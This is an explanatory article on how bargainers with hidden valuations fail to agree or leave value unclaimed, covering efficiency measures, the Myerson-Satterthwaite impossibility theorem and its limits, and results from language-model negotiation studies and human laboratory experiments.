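# How often language-model negotiators with hidden valuations fail to agree or leave value unclaimed

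## Hidden valuations and the ways a bargain can fail

In bargaining under private information, each party knows what a deal would be worth to itself but not what it would be worth to the other side. This has been a standard problem in economics since at least the early 1980s, because hidden valuations can prevent a trade that both sides would have welcomed. In recent years researchers have tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as negotiators. Firms have a practical interest in the results. Walmart already uses automated agents to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026).

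### One buyer, one seller, one object

Suppose the least a seller will accept for a used bicycle is 60 dollars and the most a buyer will pay is 100. These are their reservation prices, and each person knows only their own. The range from 60 to 100 is the zone of possible agreement, because any price in it leaves both at least as well off as no sale. The width of that range, 40 dollars, is the gains from trade, or surplus.

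If the buyer's reservation price is *b*, the seller's is *s* and they agree on a price *p*, the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. Together they gain *b* − *s*, which doesn't depend on the price. So the sale creates the 40 dollars, and the price only determines how the buyer and seller split them.

Both sides have a reason to bluff. A buyer who would pay up to 100 dollars does better by acting as if the limit were 75, and a seller who would accept 60 does better by hinting at a minimum of 85. If neither gives way, they reach an impasse and lose a joint gain of 40 dollars. An impasse is a negotiation that ends without a deal even though one would have benefited both sides.

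Management scholars often use the word "impasse" more loosely. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, also count cases where one or both parties prefer no agreement. They point out that this can be sensible even when the prices overlap, because a seller may refuse a fair offer to look tough in later negotiations. Most experiments with language models remove such motives. The negotiators have no reputation to protect and get nothing if they walk away, so failing to trade when the prices overlap is simply a loss.

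### What a language-model negotiator is

A language-model negotiator is a general-purpose model that researchers have given a role, a private limit and a set of permitted moves. The role and limit are in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a short system prompt for the buyer. It contained the product, its retail price and a budget, along with instructions to seek the lowest possible price, reject anything over budget and not reveal the budget unless necessary. The buyer and seller then chatted for up to 30 rounds, while another model, GPT-4o, extracted the current price and determined whether the buyer had accepted.

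That judging step is a weak point because in free conversation it is often unclear whether "80 dollars" is an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, avoided this problem by having models act through structured commands that a program executes. Separate commands let a model make a binding offer, answer one, send a message, look up past prices or quit. The seller posts a listing price, the buyer replies, and they alternate for at most ten rounds. Each model also writes out reasoning that the other never sees. The prompt includes advice on tactics, such as opening aggressively and pacing concessions, so the results describe how models bargain with coaching.

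*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests each model against a program, rather than another language model, whose limit, urgency and temperament are hidden. The program follows the same rules for every model, which makes it easier to tell which side caused a bad outcome.

In all these set-ups the experimenter chooses both limits and therefore knows whether a deal was possible. Observers of real markets rarely know this. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices, then traded their belongings with no fixed protocol. The models struck 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, but we can't work out from those two numbers how many of the unsold items had a willing buyer among the employees.

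### Five negotiations, three different scores

The following invented set has four negotiations with gains from trade and one without. Amounts are in dollars.

| Object | Buyer's limit | Seller's limit | Gains from trade | Outcome | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100 | 60 | 40 | Sold at 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Desk | 120 | 70 | 50 | Sold at 115 | 5 | 45 |
| Chair | 90 | 84 | 6 | Sold at 87 | 3 | 3 |
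| Lamp | 64 | 60 | 4 | No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Guitar | 50 | 70 | None | No deal | 0 | 0 |

The deal rate is the number of agreements divided by the number of negotiations. It is 3/5, or 60%, over all five negotiations and 3/4, or 75%, over the four where a good deal existed.

Joint efficiency is the total value the parties realised divided by the most they could have realised together. The available gains come to 40 + 50 + 6 + 4 = 100, and the three sales realised 96 of them, so joint efficiency is 96%. This is well above the 75% deal rate because the missed sale, the lamp, would have added only 4. If the lamp had sold and the desk had not, the deal rate would still be 75%, but joint efficiency would drop to 50%.

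Deal rate and joint efficiency can also differ with valuations from an actual experiment. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of what information to give bargaining models, the buyer's value and the seller's cost each come from a uniform distribution between 20 and 100. The experimenters keep only the profitable pairs and sort them into thin surpluses (up to 15), medium ones (15 to 35) and large ones. The sorting matters because, calculated from that distribution, roughly a third of all profitable pairs have a thin surplus, but they hold only about 9% of the total gains. Negotiators who missed all of those deals and closed the rest would have a deal rate of 66% and a joint efficiency of 91%.

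Surplus share is the part of the realised gains that one party keeps: (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) for the buyer and (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*) for the seller. In the desk sale, the buyer kept 10% and the seller 90%. That split may be unfair, and it matters a great deal to whoever sent the buyer's agent, but it doesn't reduce the total gain, which would also have been 50 dollars at a price of 95.

Published metrics can blur the difference between surplus that is lost and surplus that goes to the other side. Zhang and colleagues report "surplus efficiency", the evaluated model's own gain as a fraction of the zone, averaged over feasible cases. It equals the agreement rate multiplied by the average share the model keeps when it agrees. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed in 99.3% of feasible cases and scored 0.694. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, a ByteDance model, agreed in 99.9% and scored 0.522. Doubao was the weaker bargainer,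 but it destroyed no more value than Claude did. It scored lower because more of the surplus went to the other side.

### Wasteful terms

When the parties bargain only over the price of one object, any sale inside the zone of possible agreement is on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals that cannot be improved for one party without becoming worse for another. If they also bargain over other terms, such as quantities or delivery dates, they can agree and still leave value unclaimed.

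In Liang and Xu's experiment, a seller with a production cost of 30 per unit and a buyer who resells at 60 negotiate an order quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. The private information is one-sided, because only the buyer knows whether demand is likely to be high or low. The buyer's profit is 60 times expected sales, minus *T*, and the seller's profit is *T* − 30*q*. *T* cancels when the two are added, so the quantity determines the total value and the payment only divides it. If high demand is normally distributed with the experiment's mean of 80 and standard deviation of 10, the best order is 80 units, worth about 2,160 to the pair, while an order of 60 is worth about 1,795. Two negotiators who settle on 60 have a deal but leave 17% of the available value unclaimed, even if they split the rest evenly.

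Language models leave value behind in this way. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of models share a pool of resources, each with private projects to complete. They kept only puzzles that every model could solve alone when given all the information. Pairs that could talk still reached only 87.2% of the best joint reward when their goals were fully compatible, and 63.2% when their goals clashed most. Pairs repeatedly settled for an equal split when an unequal one would have produced more in total. Bad terms explain only part of the shortfall. In some rounds, the two models together claimed more than the pool held, so under the rules both got nothing.

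### Delay

A deal that arrives late can be worth less than the same deal struck at once. Economists express this with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is the fraction of a profit's value left after one more round of waiting. A profit π agreed in round *t* is worth π × δ^(*t* − 1). If both sides of the bicycle sale have δ = 0.9 and settle in round 3, their combined profit of 40 dollars is worth 40 × 0.81 = 32.40. If the buyer is much less patient, with δ = 0.4, and the seller's δ is still 0.9, the buyer's 20 dollars are worth 3.20 and the seller's 16.20, so the delay loses more than half the surplus. Discounted efficiency is the sum of the discounted profits divided by the undiscounted surplus.

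The share of surplus captured depends heavily on whether delay is discounted. Liang and Xu's models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the available surplus without discounting. With discounting they captured 66.2%, because they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game's theoretical solution. The strongest tier of models captured 98.9% of the surplus before discounting and the weakest 91.0%, but the two were about level after discounting (65.3% and 65.4%) because the strongest tier spent more rounds finding its better contracts.

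The 66.2% may not reflect realistic losses from delay. The discount factors in the prompts ranged from 0.9 down to 0.4, so each extra round cost a party between 10% and 60% of its profit, even though a round between two language models takes seconds. Liang and Xu call discounted efficiency a stress test and warn against reading it as anyone's real cost of waiting. It becomes realistic where each round needs, say, a manager's approval.

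### When "no deal" is the right answer

The guitar in the table was rightly left unsold, because its buyer would pay at most 50 and its seller needed at least 70. At a price of 60, each would lose 10. At 45, the buyer would gain 5 and the seller would lose 25. Their combined loss would be 20 at any price, since *b* − *s* = −20. A false agreement is a deal that leaves at least one party worse off than no deal, and every deal is a false agreement when there are no gains from trade.

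A high overall deal rate can therefore be a fault. If the guitar had sold, the deal rate across the five negotiations would have risen from 60% to 80%, but the total value would have fallen from 96 to 76. Bergemann and colleagues gave every pairing of models 400 cases with gains from trade and 200 without, so a flawless pair would close two-thirds of them. Zhu and colleagues included a setting in which the buyer's budget was only 80% of the seller's wholesale cost, so any sale meant that the buyer had exceeded its budget, the seller had sold below cost, or both. GPT-3.5 as a seller had an above-average deal rate at every budget level, including this one. It makes sense to report cases with and without gains separately, as Bergemann's and Zhang's groups do.

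False agreements can also happen when both sides could gain from a deal. If the bicycle's buyer paid 105, the buyer would lose 5 and the seller would gain 45. Joint efficiency would still be 100%, because the bicycle went to the person who valued it more. This error doesn't show up in any measure of total value, so it has to be counted separately.

People make the same mistake. *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* (Tuncel et al., 2016) found that participants chose an option that was against their own interests more often when it was labelled "Agreement" than when it was labelled "Option A". *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* (Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson, 2014) found that, in a real-estate negotiation where the best outcome was to walk away, teams of two or three walked away more often than individuals.

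### What to measure against

The most demanding benchmark is the value the parties would realise if everyone knew every valuation and every worthwhile trade went through. Economists call this the first best, and it is the denominator in joint efficiency. It is a harsh standard for bargainers who do not know each other's limits.

A fairer benchmark is the second best, the largest gains that any trading rules can achieve when the parties may misstate their valuations, can walk away, and receive no outside subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the second best falls short of the first best whenever the possible values and costs overlap, as *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021) recounts. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the second best is always at least half of the first-best gains.

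The last yardstick is human performance, which is the hardest to use well. Schweinsberg and colleagues found that the standard classroom and laboratory exercises steer participants towards agreement through their wording, payoffs and the presence of a professor who expects a deal. A human deal rate from one of those exercises is a fair comparison only for a model that faced the same exercise.

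## What bargaining theory says must be lost

The second best falls short of the first best because a party with a hidden limit can always act as if the limit were different. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) works out the resulting loss when one seller and one buyer bargain over a single object. The result covers every way of bargaining, from a single exchange of sealed offers to prolonged haggling.

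### The theorem

The theorem has five main conditions:

- Each party knows its own reservation price and sees the other's as an independent random draw from a known range, in which every value is possible.
- The two ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile.
- Participation is voluntary. A party that knows its own limit, but not the other's, must expect to do at least as well as it would with no deal.
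- Neither party can expect to gain by imitating someone with a different limit. Economists call this incentive compatibility.
- Nobody outside the bargain puts in money, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

The two parties are also risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. Under these conditions, no procedure can always produce a sale when the buyer's limit is above the seller's and never produce one otherwise.

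The theorem needs the participation condition, even though that condition lets a party lose on a particular deal as long as it expects to gain on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found procedures that are fully efficient without a subsidy, but under those procedures some parties, once they know their own limits, may expect to lose from taking part.

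### One proof for every way of bargaining

The revelation principle allows one proof to cover both the structured offers in Bergemann and colleagues' experiment and the free chat in Zhu and colleagues'.

Suppose the two sides of a bargaining game are in equilibrium. Each has a plan for every limit it might have, and neither could do better with a different plan. Now suppose each side instead privately reports a limit to a referee, who carries out the plans for those limits and imposes the result. Neither side can gain by lying about its limit. If a buyer with a limit of 100 dollars gained by reporting 75, the same buyer would have gained by following the 75-dollar plan in the original game, so the original plans would not have been an equilibrium.

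For every equilibrium of every bargaining game, there is an equivalent game in which both parties honestly report their valuations to a referee and get the same outcomes. Proving that none of these honest-reporting games is fully efficient is therefore enough to prove that no bargaining game is fully efficient.

### What honesty costs

Suppose a seller whose limit is 60 dollars sells half the time and gains 4 dollars on average. A seller whose limit is 50 dollars could imitate the first and gain 10 dollars more on each sale, for an average of 4 + 10 × ½ = 9 dollars. Any procedure that gives the 50-dollar seller no reason to misstate the limit must therefore let that seller gain at least 9 dollars on average.

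The same reasoning applies at every limit. If a seller's limit is a dollar lower, the seller's expected gain must be higher by one dollar times the probability of trading, and the same holds for a buyer whose limit is a dollar higher. Economists call these extra gains information rents. Everyone receives one except the seller with the highest possible limit and the buyer with the lowest, who would gain nothing by pretending to have a different limit.

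The rents have to come out of the surplus that the trades create. Whatever remains after paying them goes to those two worst-off types. Let *F*(*s*) be the probability that the seller's limit is *s* or lower and *f*(*s*) its density, with *G*(*b*) and *g*(*b*) the same for the buyer. Myerson and Satterthwaite's central identity is then:

expected gain of the highest-limit seller + expected gain of the lowest-limit buyer = average of [*v*(*b*) − *c*(*s*)] over all pairs, counting pairs that don't trade as zero

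where *v*(*b*) = *b* − (1 − *G*(*b*))/*g*(*b*) and *c*(*s*) = *s* + *F*(*s*)/*f*(*s*).

The terms *v*(*b*) and *c*(*s*) are "virtual" valuations, the true limits adjusted for rents. If a procedure lets sellers with limit *s* trade more often, it must also pay more to every seller with a lower limit, because those sellers could claim their limit is *s*. The ratio *F*(*s*)/*f*(*s*) measures how many sellers have lower limits relative to those at *s*.

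Voluntary participation means that neither gain on the left can be negative. Now suppose that trade happens exactly when *b* exceeds *s*. The right-hand side then simplifies to

−∫ *F*(*t*)(1 − *G*(*t*)) d*t*, with *t* running from the buyer's lowest possible limit to the seller's highest.

The product inside the integral is the probability that the seller's limit is below *t* and the buyer's is above it. This probability is positive throughout the overlap, so the whole expression is negative. So at least one of the worst-off types expects to lose by taking part and would rather stay out.

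*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) reaches the same conclusion with an argument that is easier to picture. One sure way to make both parties honest is to give each of them the entire surplus. In the bicycle sale, where the surplus is 40 dollars, the buyer would pay 60, the seller would receive 100, and someone else would have to supply the missing 40. The referee could charge entry fees to recover this money, but a fee can't exceed what the worst-off type expects to gain, or that type won't take part. When the ranges overlap, the fees never cover the deficit.

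### Limits spread evenly between 0 and 1

In the standard example, both limits are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The virtual valuations are then *v*(*b*) = 2*b* − 1 and *c*(*s*) = 2*s*, and the participation condition requires the gap *b* − *s* to average at least 1/2 among the pairs that trade. If every worthwhile trade went through, the gap would average only 1/3.

A subsidy from an outsider could make up the difference. The smallest sufficient subsidy, by the formula above, is ∫ *t*(1 − *t*) d*t* = 1/6. The buyer's limit is higher than the seller's half the time, and when it is, the average gap is 1/3, so the expected gains from trade are also 1/6.

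Without a subsidy, some beneficial trades must be given up, and dropping those with the smallest gaps loses the least value. If the parties trade only when the gap is at least *k*, the average gap among trades is (1 + 2*k*)/3, which reaches 1/2 when *k* = 1/4. Trading only at gaps of at least 1/4 is the second best. It realises gains of 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or 27/32 (84%). Trade would be worthwhile with probability 1/2 but occurs with probability 9/32, so only 9/16 (56%) of the beneficial deals go through.

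Even at best, self-interested bargainers here miss 44% of the good deals and lose 16% of the value. No other procedure achieves a higher deal rate, because dropping the deals with the smallest gaps first is also the quickest way to raise the average gap. A researcher who saw only the 56% deal rate might conclude that the negotiators negotiated badly.

A profit-seeking intermediary increases the loss. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a profit-maximizing broker who controls the only channel between the two parties will let them trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. Only a quarter of the beneficial deals then happen, and they produce half the possible gains, part of which the broker keeps.

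### A simple rule that reaches the second best

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a procedure that real people could use. The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise there is no deal. When both limits are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which a seller with limit *s* asks 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with limit *b* bids 2*b*/3 + 1/12.

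The buyer's formula follows from the seller's. If the seller uses the formula above, asks are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. A buyer who bids *β* then trades with probability (3/2)(*β* − 1/4), at an average price of 3*β*/4 + 1/16. A higher bid makes a deal more likely but raises the price. The buyer's expected gain is the probability of a deal times the difference between *b* and the average price, and it is largest at *β* = 2*b*/3 + 1/12. A similar calculation gives the seller's formula.

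Under these formulas, the bid is at least as high as the ask exactly when *b* − *s* is at least 1/4. This is the second-best rule, so no other procedure does better in this example. In dollars, with limits between 0 and 100, the bicycle's buyer (limit 100) bids 75 and its seller (limit 60) asks 65, and they trade at 70. But a buyer with a limit of 70 bids 55, and a seller with a limit of 48 asks 57. The bid is 2 dollars below the ask, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 22 dollars.

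The same rule also has much worse equilibria. If the seller always asks 100 and the buyer always bids 0, neither can gain by changing alone, and nothing sells. In another equilibrium, each side names 50 if it wouldn't lose money at that price, and otherwise names a price that rules out a deal. This closes half of the beneficial deals and captures 75% of the gains. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria whose efficiency ranges from the second best down to zero. The paper calls this discouraging for practical use, unless bargainers stick to straight-line formulas like the ones above. Laboratory experiments later tested whether they do.

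The rule also works only if both parties can commit to it. After the bids of 55 and 57, both can infer that a deal would be worth 22 dollars, yet the rule requires them to walk away. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that this happens with probability 7/32. Most people would start talking again. But if they expect to do so, they have less reason to make a serious first bid, and the equilibrium may break down. Language models with ten rounds of offers are in this position, so there is no reason to expect them to reach the second best, even if they bargain shrewdly.

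### When the theorem doesn't apply

The easiest way to avoid lost deals is for both sides to be certain that trade would benefit them. If everyone knows that the seller would accept $60 and the buyer would pay $80, they can trade at $70 every time without revealing their exact limits. But the terms then can't respond to anyone's private circumstances. Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, study bargains in which both sides know that agreement is efficient but not how good the other's outside option is. If those options are independent, then under any fully efficient procedure, having a better option doesn't improve the deal a party can expect. The usual advice that a strong alternative gives a negotiator power can therefore hold for hidden alternatives only if some negotiations fail.

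This escape may fail even when every pair has some price that suits both. Van Damme and Lang show that a voluntary and fully efficient procedure may not exist if no single agreement suits every possible pair. Their result is relevant to experiments such as *Who Should Know What?*, which discard the unprofitable pairs. A buyer who knew about the filtering would still learn only that some price suits both sides, not which price.

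The theorem can also fail if the limits take only a few values. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's limit is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each equally likely. A sale is worthwhile only when the seller's limit is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces a sale only in that case. The theorem holds again if even a small probability is spread over the values in between. But an experimenter who uses a few round numbers as limits may have removed the loss without noticing.

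Correlated limits can help too. Suppose buyers who value a bicycle highly tend to meet sellers who also value it highly. A buyer's limit then carries information about the seller's, and a referee can attach a side bet on the seller's report to each report the buyer might make. A well-designed bet attracts only a buyer whose limit is the one reported. Neeman (2004) shows that the strongest of these results, in which the referee recovers all the information rents, depend on the hidden assumption that a person's beliefs about others reveal that person's own valuation. If two buyers can have the same beliefs but different limits, the referee can't use the bets to distinguish them.

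Shared ownership is another way to remove the conflict. Lecture notes from Ohio State University give the example of two people who each own half of an object and whose valuations are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each reports a valuation, and whoever reports the higher one takes the whole object and pays the other a third of that figure. Honest reporting is optimal because neither person knows in advance whether they will buy, and want a low price, or sell, and want a high one. Ausubel and colleagues report that an efficient split-up is possible in this example as long as neither partner owns more than 78.9%. The worst case for efficiency is a seller who owns everything and a buyer who owns nothing.

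The last way to avoid these losses is for the parties to be honest even when lying would get them a better deal. If both stated their true limits and split the difference, every deal that could benefit both would go through. Such honesty is usually unrealistic to expect from people, but less so from language models, because their training and instructions need not make them pursue their side's interest as far as they could.

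### When only one side has a secret

If the seller's limit is public and only the buyer's is hidden, no value has to be lost. Every worthwhile sale happens if the price equals the seller's limit, although the seller then gains nothing.

Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms*, illustrate the trade-off with a seller whose limit is 0 and a buyer whose limit is uniform between 0 and 1. If 1 represents 100 dollars, the possible gains average 50 dollars. A seller who can name one final price will choose 50 dollars, which earns 25 on average, but half the buyers refuse and a quarter of the possible gains are lost. At a price of 20 dollars, the seller averages 16 and the buyer 32, for a total of 96% of the possible gains. The loss here occurs because the seller seeks a larger share, and a different procedure could avoid it.

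A seller often can't stick to a final price, though. Suppose the seller's limit is 0 dollars, the buyer's is equally likely to be 100 or 40, and each round of delay reduces the value of a gain by 10%. The seller would like to hold out for 100, but once the buyer has refused, it makes sense to drop to 40. A buyer with a limit of 100 expects this and will pay at most 46 now, because a gain of 54 now is worth the same as a gain of 60 next round. So the seller opens at 46, the high-limit buyer accepts, and the low-limit buyer waits a round and pays 40. Every buyer gets a deal, and the delay costs about 3% of the total gains.

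In this model, a buyer proves that their limit is low by delaying. Any buyer can claim to have a low limit, but a high-limit buyer loses more by waiting because they have more to gain from a deal. Ausubel and colleagues describe a version by Admati and Perry in which a buyer can refuse to communicate for as long as they like. Suppose the two limits are the same as before, both parties are very patient and can make counteroffers, and the seller thinks the high limit is likely enough. The seller then opens at about 50, and the low-limit buyer goes silent and eventually offers about 20. To be convincing, the silence must last until a deal has lost 37.5% of its value, since only then would a high-limit buyer rather pay 50 at once. Both sides would prefer to settle as soon as the silence begins, so the signal works only if the buyer can't be reached.

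Such delays should shrink when offers come quickly, a prediction known as the Coase conjecture. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that, with an interest rate of 10% a year and a buyer whose limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and some maximum, a seller opens at 4.2% of that maximum when making weekly offers and at 1.63% when making daily ones. Two language models exchange offers in seconds, so on this theory a seller with a known limit would have almost no power to hold out. But the prediction assumes that a buyer's response to a price doesn't depend on earlier bargaining. If the response can depend on it, and the smallest possible gains are close to zero, long delays can survive in equilibrium.

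The two-sided theorem also covers delay. Ausubel and colleagues point out that a deal delayed until it has lost a fifth of its value is mathematically equivalent to a deal with an 80% chance of happening. The unavoidable loss can therefore come from slow agreements instead of failed ones, so a deal rate near 100% doesn't rule it out.

When only one side has private information, much more value is lost if that information concerns quality. Suppose only the seller knows how good a used car is, the seller's limit is uniform between 0 and 10,000 dollars, and every car is worth 50% more to the buyer. Both sides know that every trade is worthwhile. But at a price of 6,000, only sellers with limits below 6,000 will sell. Their limits average 3,000, so the buyer would pay 6,000 for a car worth 4,500 to them on average. The buyer would also lose on average at any other price. Ausubel and colleagues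 show that no procedure can produce trade in this example unless cars are worth at least twice as much to buyers as to sellers.

### Groups in which everyone must agree

Adding people can reduce the loss if they compete, or increase it if each holds a veto. In a market with *m* buyers and *m* sellers, where the price balances supply and demand, a trader who is too greedy loses the deal to someone else. The share of the gains lost to private information then falls roughly in proportion to 1/*m*², according to work by Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams that Ausubel and colleagues summarise.

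Unanimous consent has the opposite effect. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a group that can accept a proposal only if every member agrees. Each member privately knows how much they would gain or lose from acceptance, and these values are independent. They prove that, under very mild conditions, the probability of efficient acceptance goes to zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that accepting is efficient.

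Suppose 1,000 landowners are deciding whether to drain a marsh at a cost of 40 dollars each. The work is worth between 0 and 100 dollars to each of them, uniformly distributed, so the total benefit is about 50,000 dollars and the total cost is 40,000. Those who benefit most could pay extra and compensate the rest, but each landowner would like to claim no benefit and receive compensation. This bluff is risky in a group of two because it might well stop the project, but in a group of 1,000, one person's claim changes the total by at most 100 dollars and will almost never affect the decision. Nearly everyone therefore has a reason to bluff, and the project isn't funded. In the proof, the average virtual value in a large group approaches the lowest possible value, which here is zero, far below the cost of 40 dollars per person.

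Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, extend the result to groups whose members know a good deal about their neighbours but little about people further away. They consider anonymous procedures, in which the outcome depends on what people report and not on who they are. As the group grows, the outcome stops depending on anyone's preferences. Either almost nothing changes or the group forces the change on some members. Side bets could in principle avoid this, but the organiser would need to know what each member believes about every other member. Lehrer and Neeman think that is unrealistic in a large group, but concede that some readers may find the restriction to anonymous procedures unjustified.

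Their most striking real case is American oil. People generally agreed that it was efficient to run an oil field as a single unit rather than as separate competing holdings. Yet as late as 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were not completely unified. Other obstacles may have contributed. The theorems also describe what happens as a group grows without limit, so they don't give a failure rate for a committee of five.

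### What the theorem leaves open

Even with two parties, no single failure rate applies to all negotiations, because the second best depends on the distributions from which the parties' limits are drawn. The figures below come from applying Myerson and Satterthwaite's method to three cases. The seller's limit is uniform between $0 and $100 in each case, and only the buyer's range changes.

| Buyer's limit, uniform between | Smallest gap at which the second best trades | Share of possible gains kept | Share of beneficial deals closed |
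|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 25 | 84% | 56% |
| 50 and 150 | 36 | 91% | 72% |
| 100 and 200 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

A deal rate of 72% would be the best possible in the second case and a poor result in the third. Any bound for a tournament between language models must therefore come from that tournament's own distribution of limits.

Some guarantees hold more widely, but they are loose. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that the loss is at most half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median limit is below the buyer's. Liu and colleagues proved that the second best always keeps at least half of the possible gains, even without that condition. A year earlier, the best general guarantee Babaioff and colleagues could cite was 1/3.15, or about 32%.

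The theorem is also about averages in equilibrium, so a particular pair of agents can do better. But mistakes alone may not be enough to avoid the loss. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (Rubbini, 2023) shows that the impossibility extends to many models of imperfect reasoning, including "level-k" players, who think only a limited number of steps ahead about what the other side will do. The result applies when the procedure has to produce the same outcomes whatever the players expect of each other. It doesn't apply to models where people may fail to notice that they could profit by acting as if they had a different price limit.

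If two language models with limits drawn uniformly between 0 and 100 captured 95% of the possible gains, the theorem would imply that at least one of the models' owners sometimes expects to lose by taking part, or could do better by typing a false limit into the prompt.

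## How people fare in laboratory bargaining

In laboratory experiments with people, as in those with language models, the experimenter assigns each bargainer's limit and so knows exactly how much a pair loses by not trading. The participants are usually students, who earn money in proportion to their profit.

### One sealed price each

Much of this work uses Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-bid rule, under which any sale takes place at the midpoint of the buyer's and seller's prices. The rule has so many equilibria that theory alone couldn't predict how people would use it. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (Radner and Schotter, 1989) reports eight experiments in which people captured a large portion of the gains from trade. Their bids broadly resembled those in the linear equilibrium, which captures 84% of the gains in the standard example.

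*Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (Daniel, Seale and Rapoport, 1998) also found that bids matched that equilibrium well, over 50 rounds in settings where theory calls for heavy bluffing. In *Reinforcement-Based Adaptive Learning in Asymmetric Two-Person Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Rapoport, Daniel and Seale, 1998), the same two people bargained with each other for 50 rounds, one with better information, and their bids still followed the equilibrium's general pattern.

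People can bid roughly as the equilibrium predicts and still lose more of the gains from trade than they would in equilibrium. *An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information* (Sopher and Sopher, 2012) used the standard example, in which both sides' limits are drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. Participants captured 73% of the possible gains, although this result comes from a single session with 18 people.

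In Parco and Murphy's (2012) *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, sellers had limits between 0 and 100 and buyers had limits between 0 and 200. Pairs closed about 70% of the beneficial deals and captured 86.2% of the gains. In the game's linear equilibrium, a sale happens whenever the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 50, which closes 67% of the beneficial deals and captures 89% of the gains. People therefore made slightly more deals than predicted but captured slightly less value, so some of the deals they missed had large gains.

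Bluffing seems to be partly a habit. Parco and Murphy also ran a version with an outside bonus, set so that a seller earned the buyer's bid minus the seller's limit. The seller's asking price then affected only whether a sale happened, so asking for the true limit was best whatever the buyer did. The instructions gave the earnings formula, and participants had 50 rounds to learn. Sellers still asked for more than five units above their limit in 40.5% of rounds, and pairs missed about 11% of the beneficial deals.

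Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, tested a case where every beneficial sale can happen in theory. The seller's cost was 10 or 70 and the buyer's value was 30 or 90, each equally likely. If low-cost sellers and low-value buyers all name a price of 30, while high-cost sellers and high-value buyers all name 70, every beneficial sale happens and nobody can gain by naming a different price.

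People didn't play this way. When the gap between the limits was 80, they traded 85% of the time. When it was 20, they traded 55% of the time if both limits were high and 44% if both were low. The three kinds of pairs that allowed a beneficial trade were equally likely, so people completed about 61% of the good deals and captured about 73% of the possible gains. A second version used costs of 5 or 70 and values of 30 or 95, which allowed a fully efficient equilibrium in which everyone could profit. People did only somewhat better, completing about 68% of the good deals and capturing about 81% of the gains.

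Possajennikov and Saran suggest that people reason only a step or two ahead, which happens to look like equilibrium play in the standard example. A buyer who thinks every asking price from 0 to 100 is equally likely should bid two-thirds of their limit. A buyer who expects the seller to reason in the same simple way should bid about 11 dollars more. If a quarter of buyers are the first kind and the rest are the second, the average bid is two-thirds of the limit plus 8.33 dollars, which is the bid in the linear equilibrium. Simulated players who started with this reasoning and gradually adjusted towards more profitable prices reproduced most of the experiment's patterns.

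Simultaneous pricing may cause some of the lost gains. *Efficiency of Alternative Bargaining Procedures*, a review of experiments with hidden information, concludes that a single simultaneous exchange does worse than letting either the buyer or the seller offer first. Theory predicts the opposite in the standard example, where a seller who names one final price would produce 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% in the linear equilibrium of the simultaneous exchange.

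### Talking before bidding

People bargain better when they can talk. *Using Machine Learning to understand Bargaining Experiments* (Camerer, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that theory typically predicts behaviour surprisingly well when people make a single offer without words, but that people who can communicate freely reach agreement more often than theory predicts. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), people who talked before submitting sealed bids exceeded the equilibrium level of efficiency, especially if they talked face to face.

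Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers talk as well as bids, so these results suggest that some people pass up profitable lies.

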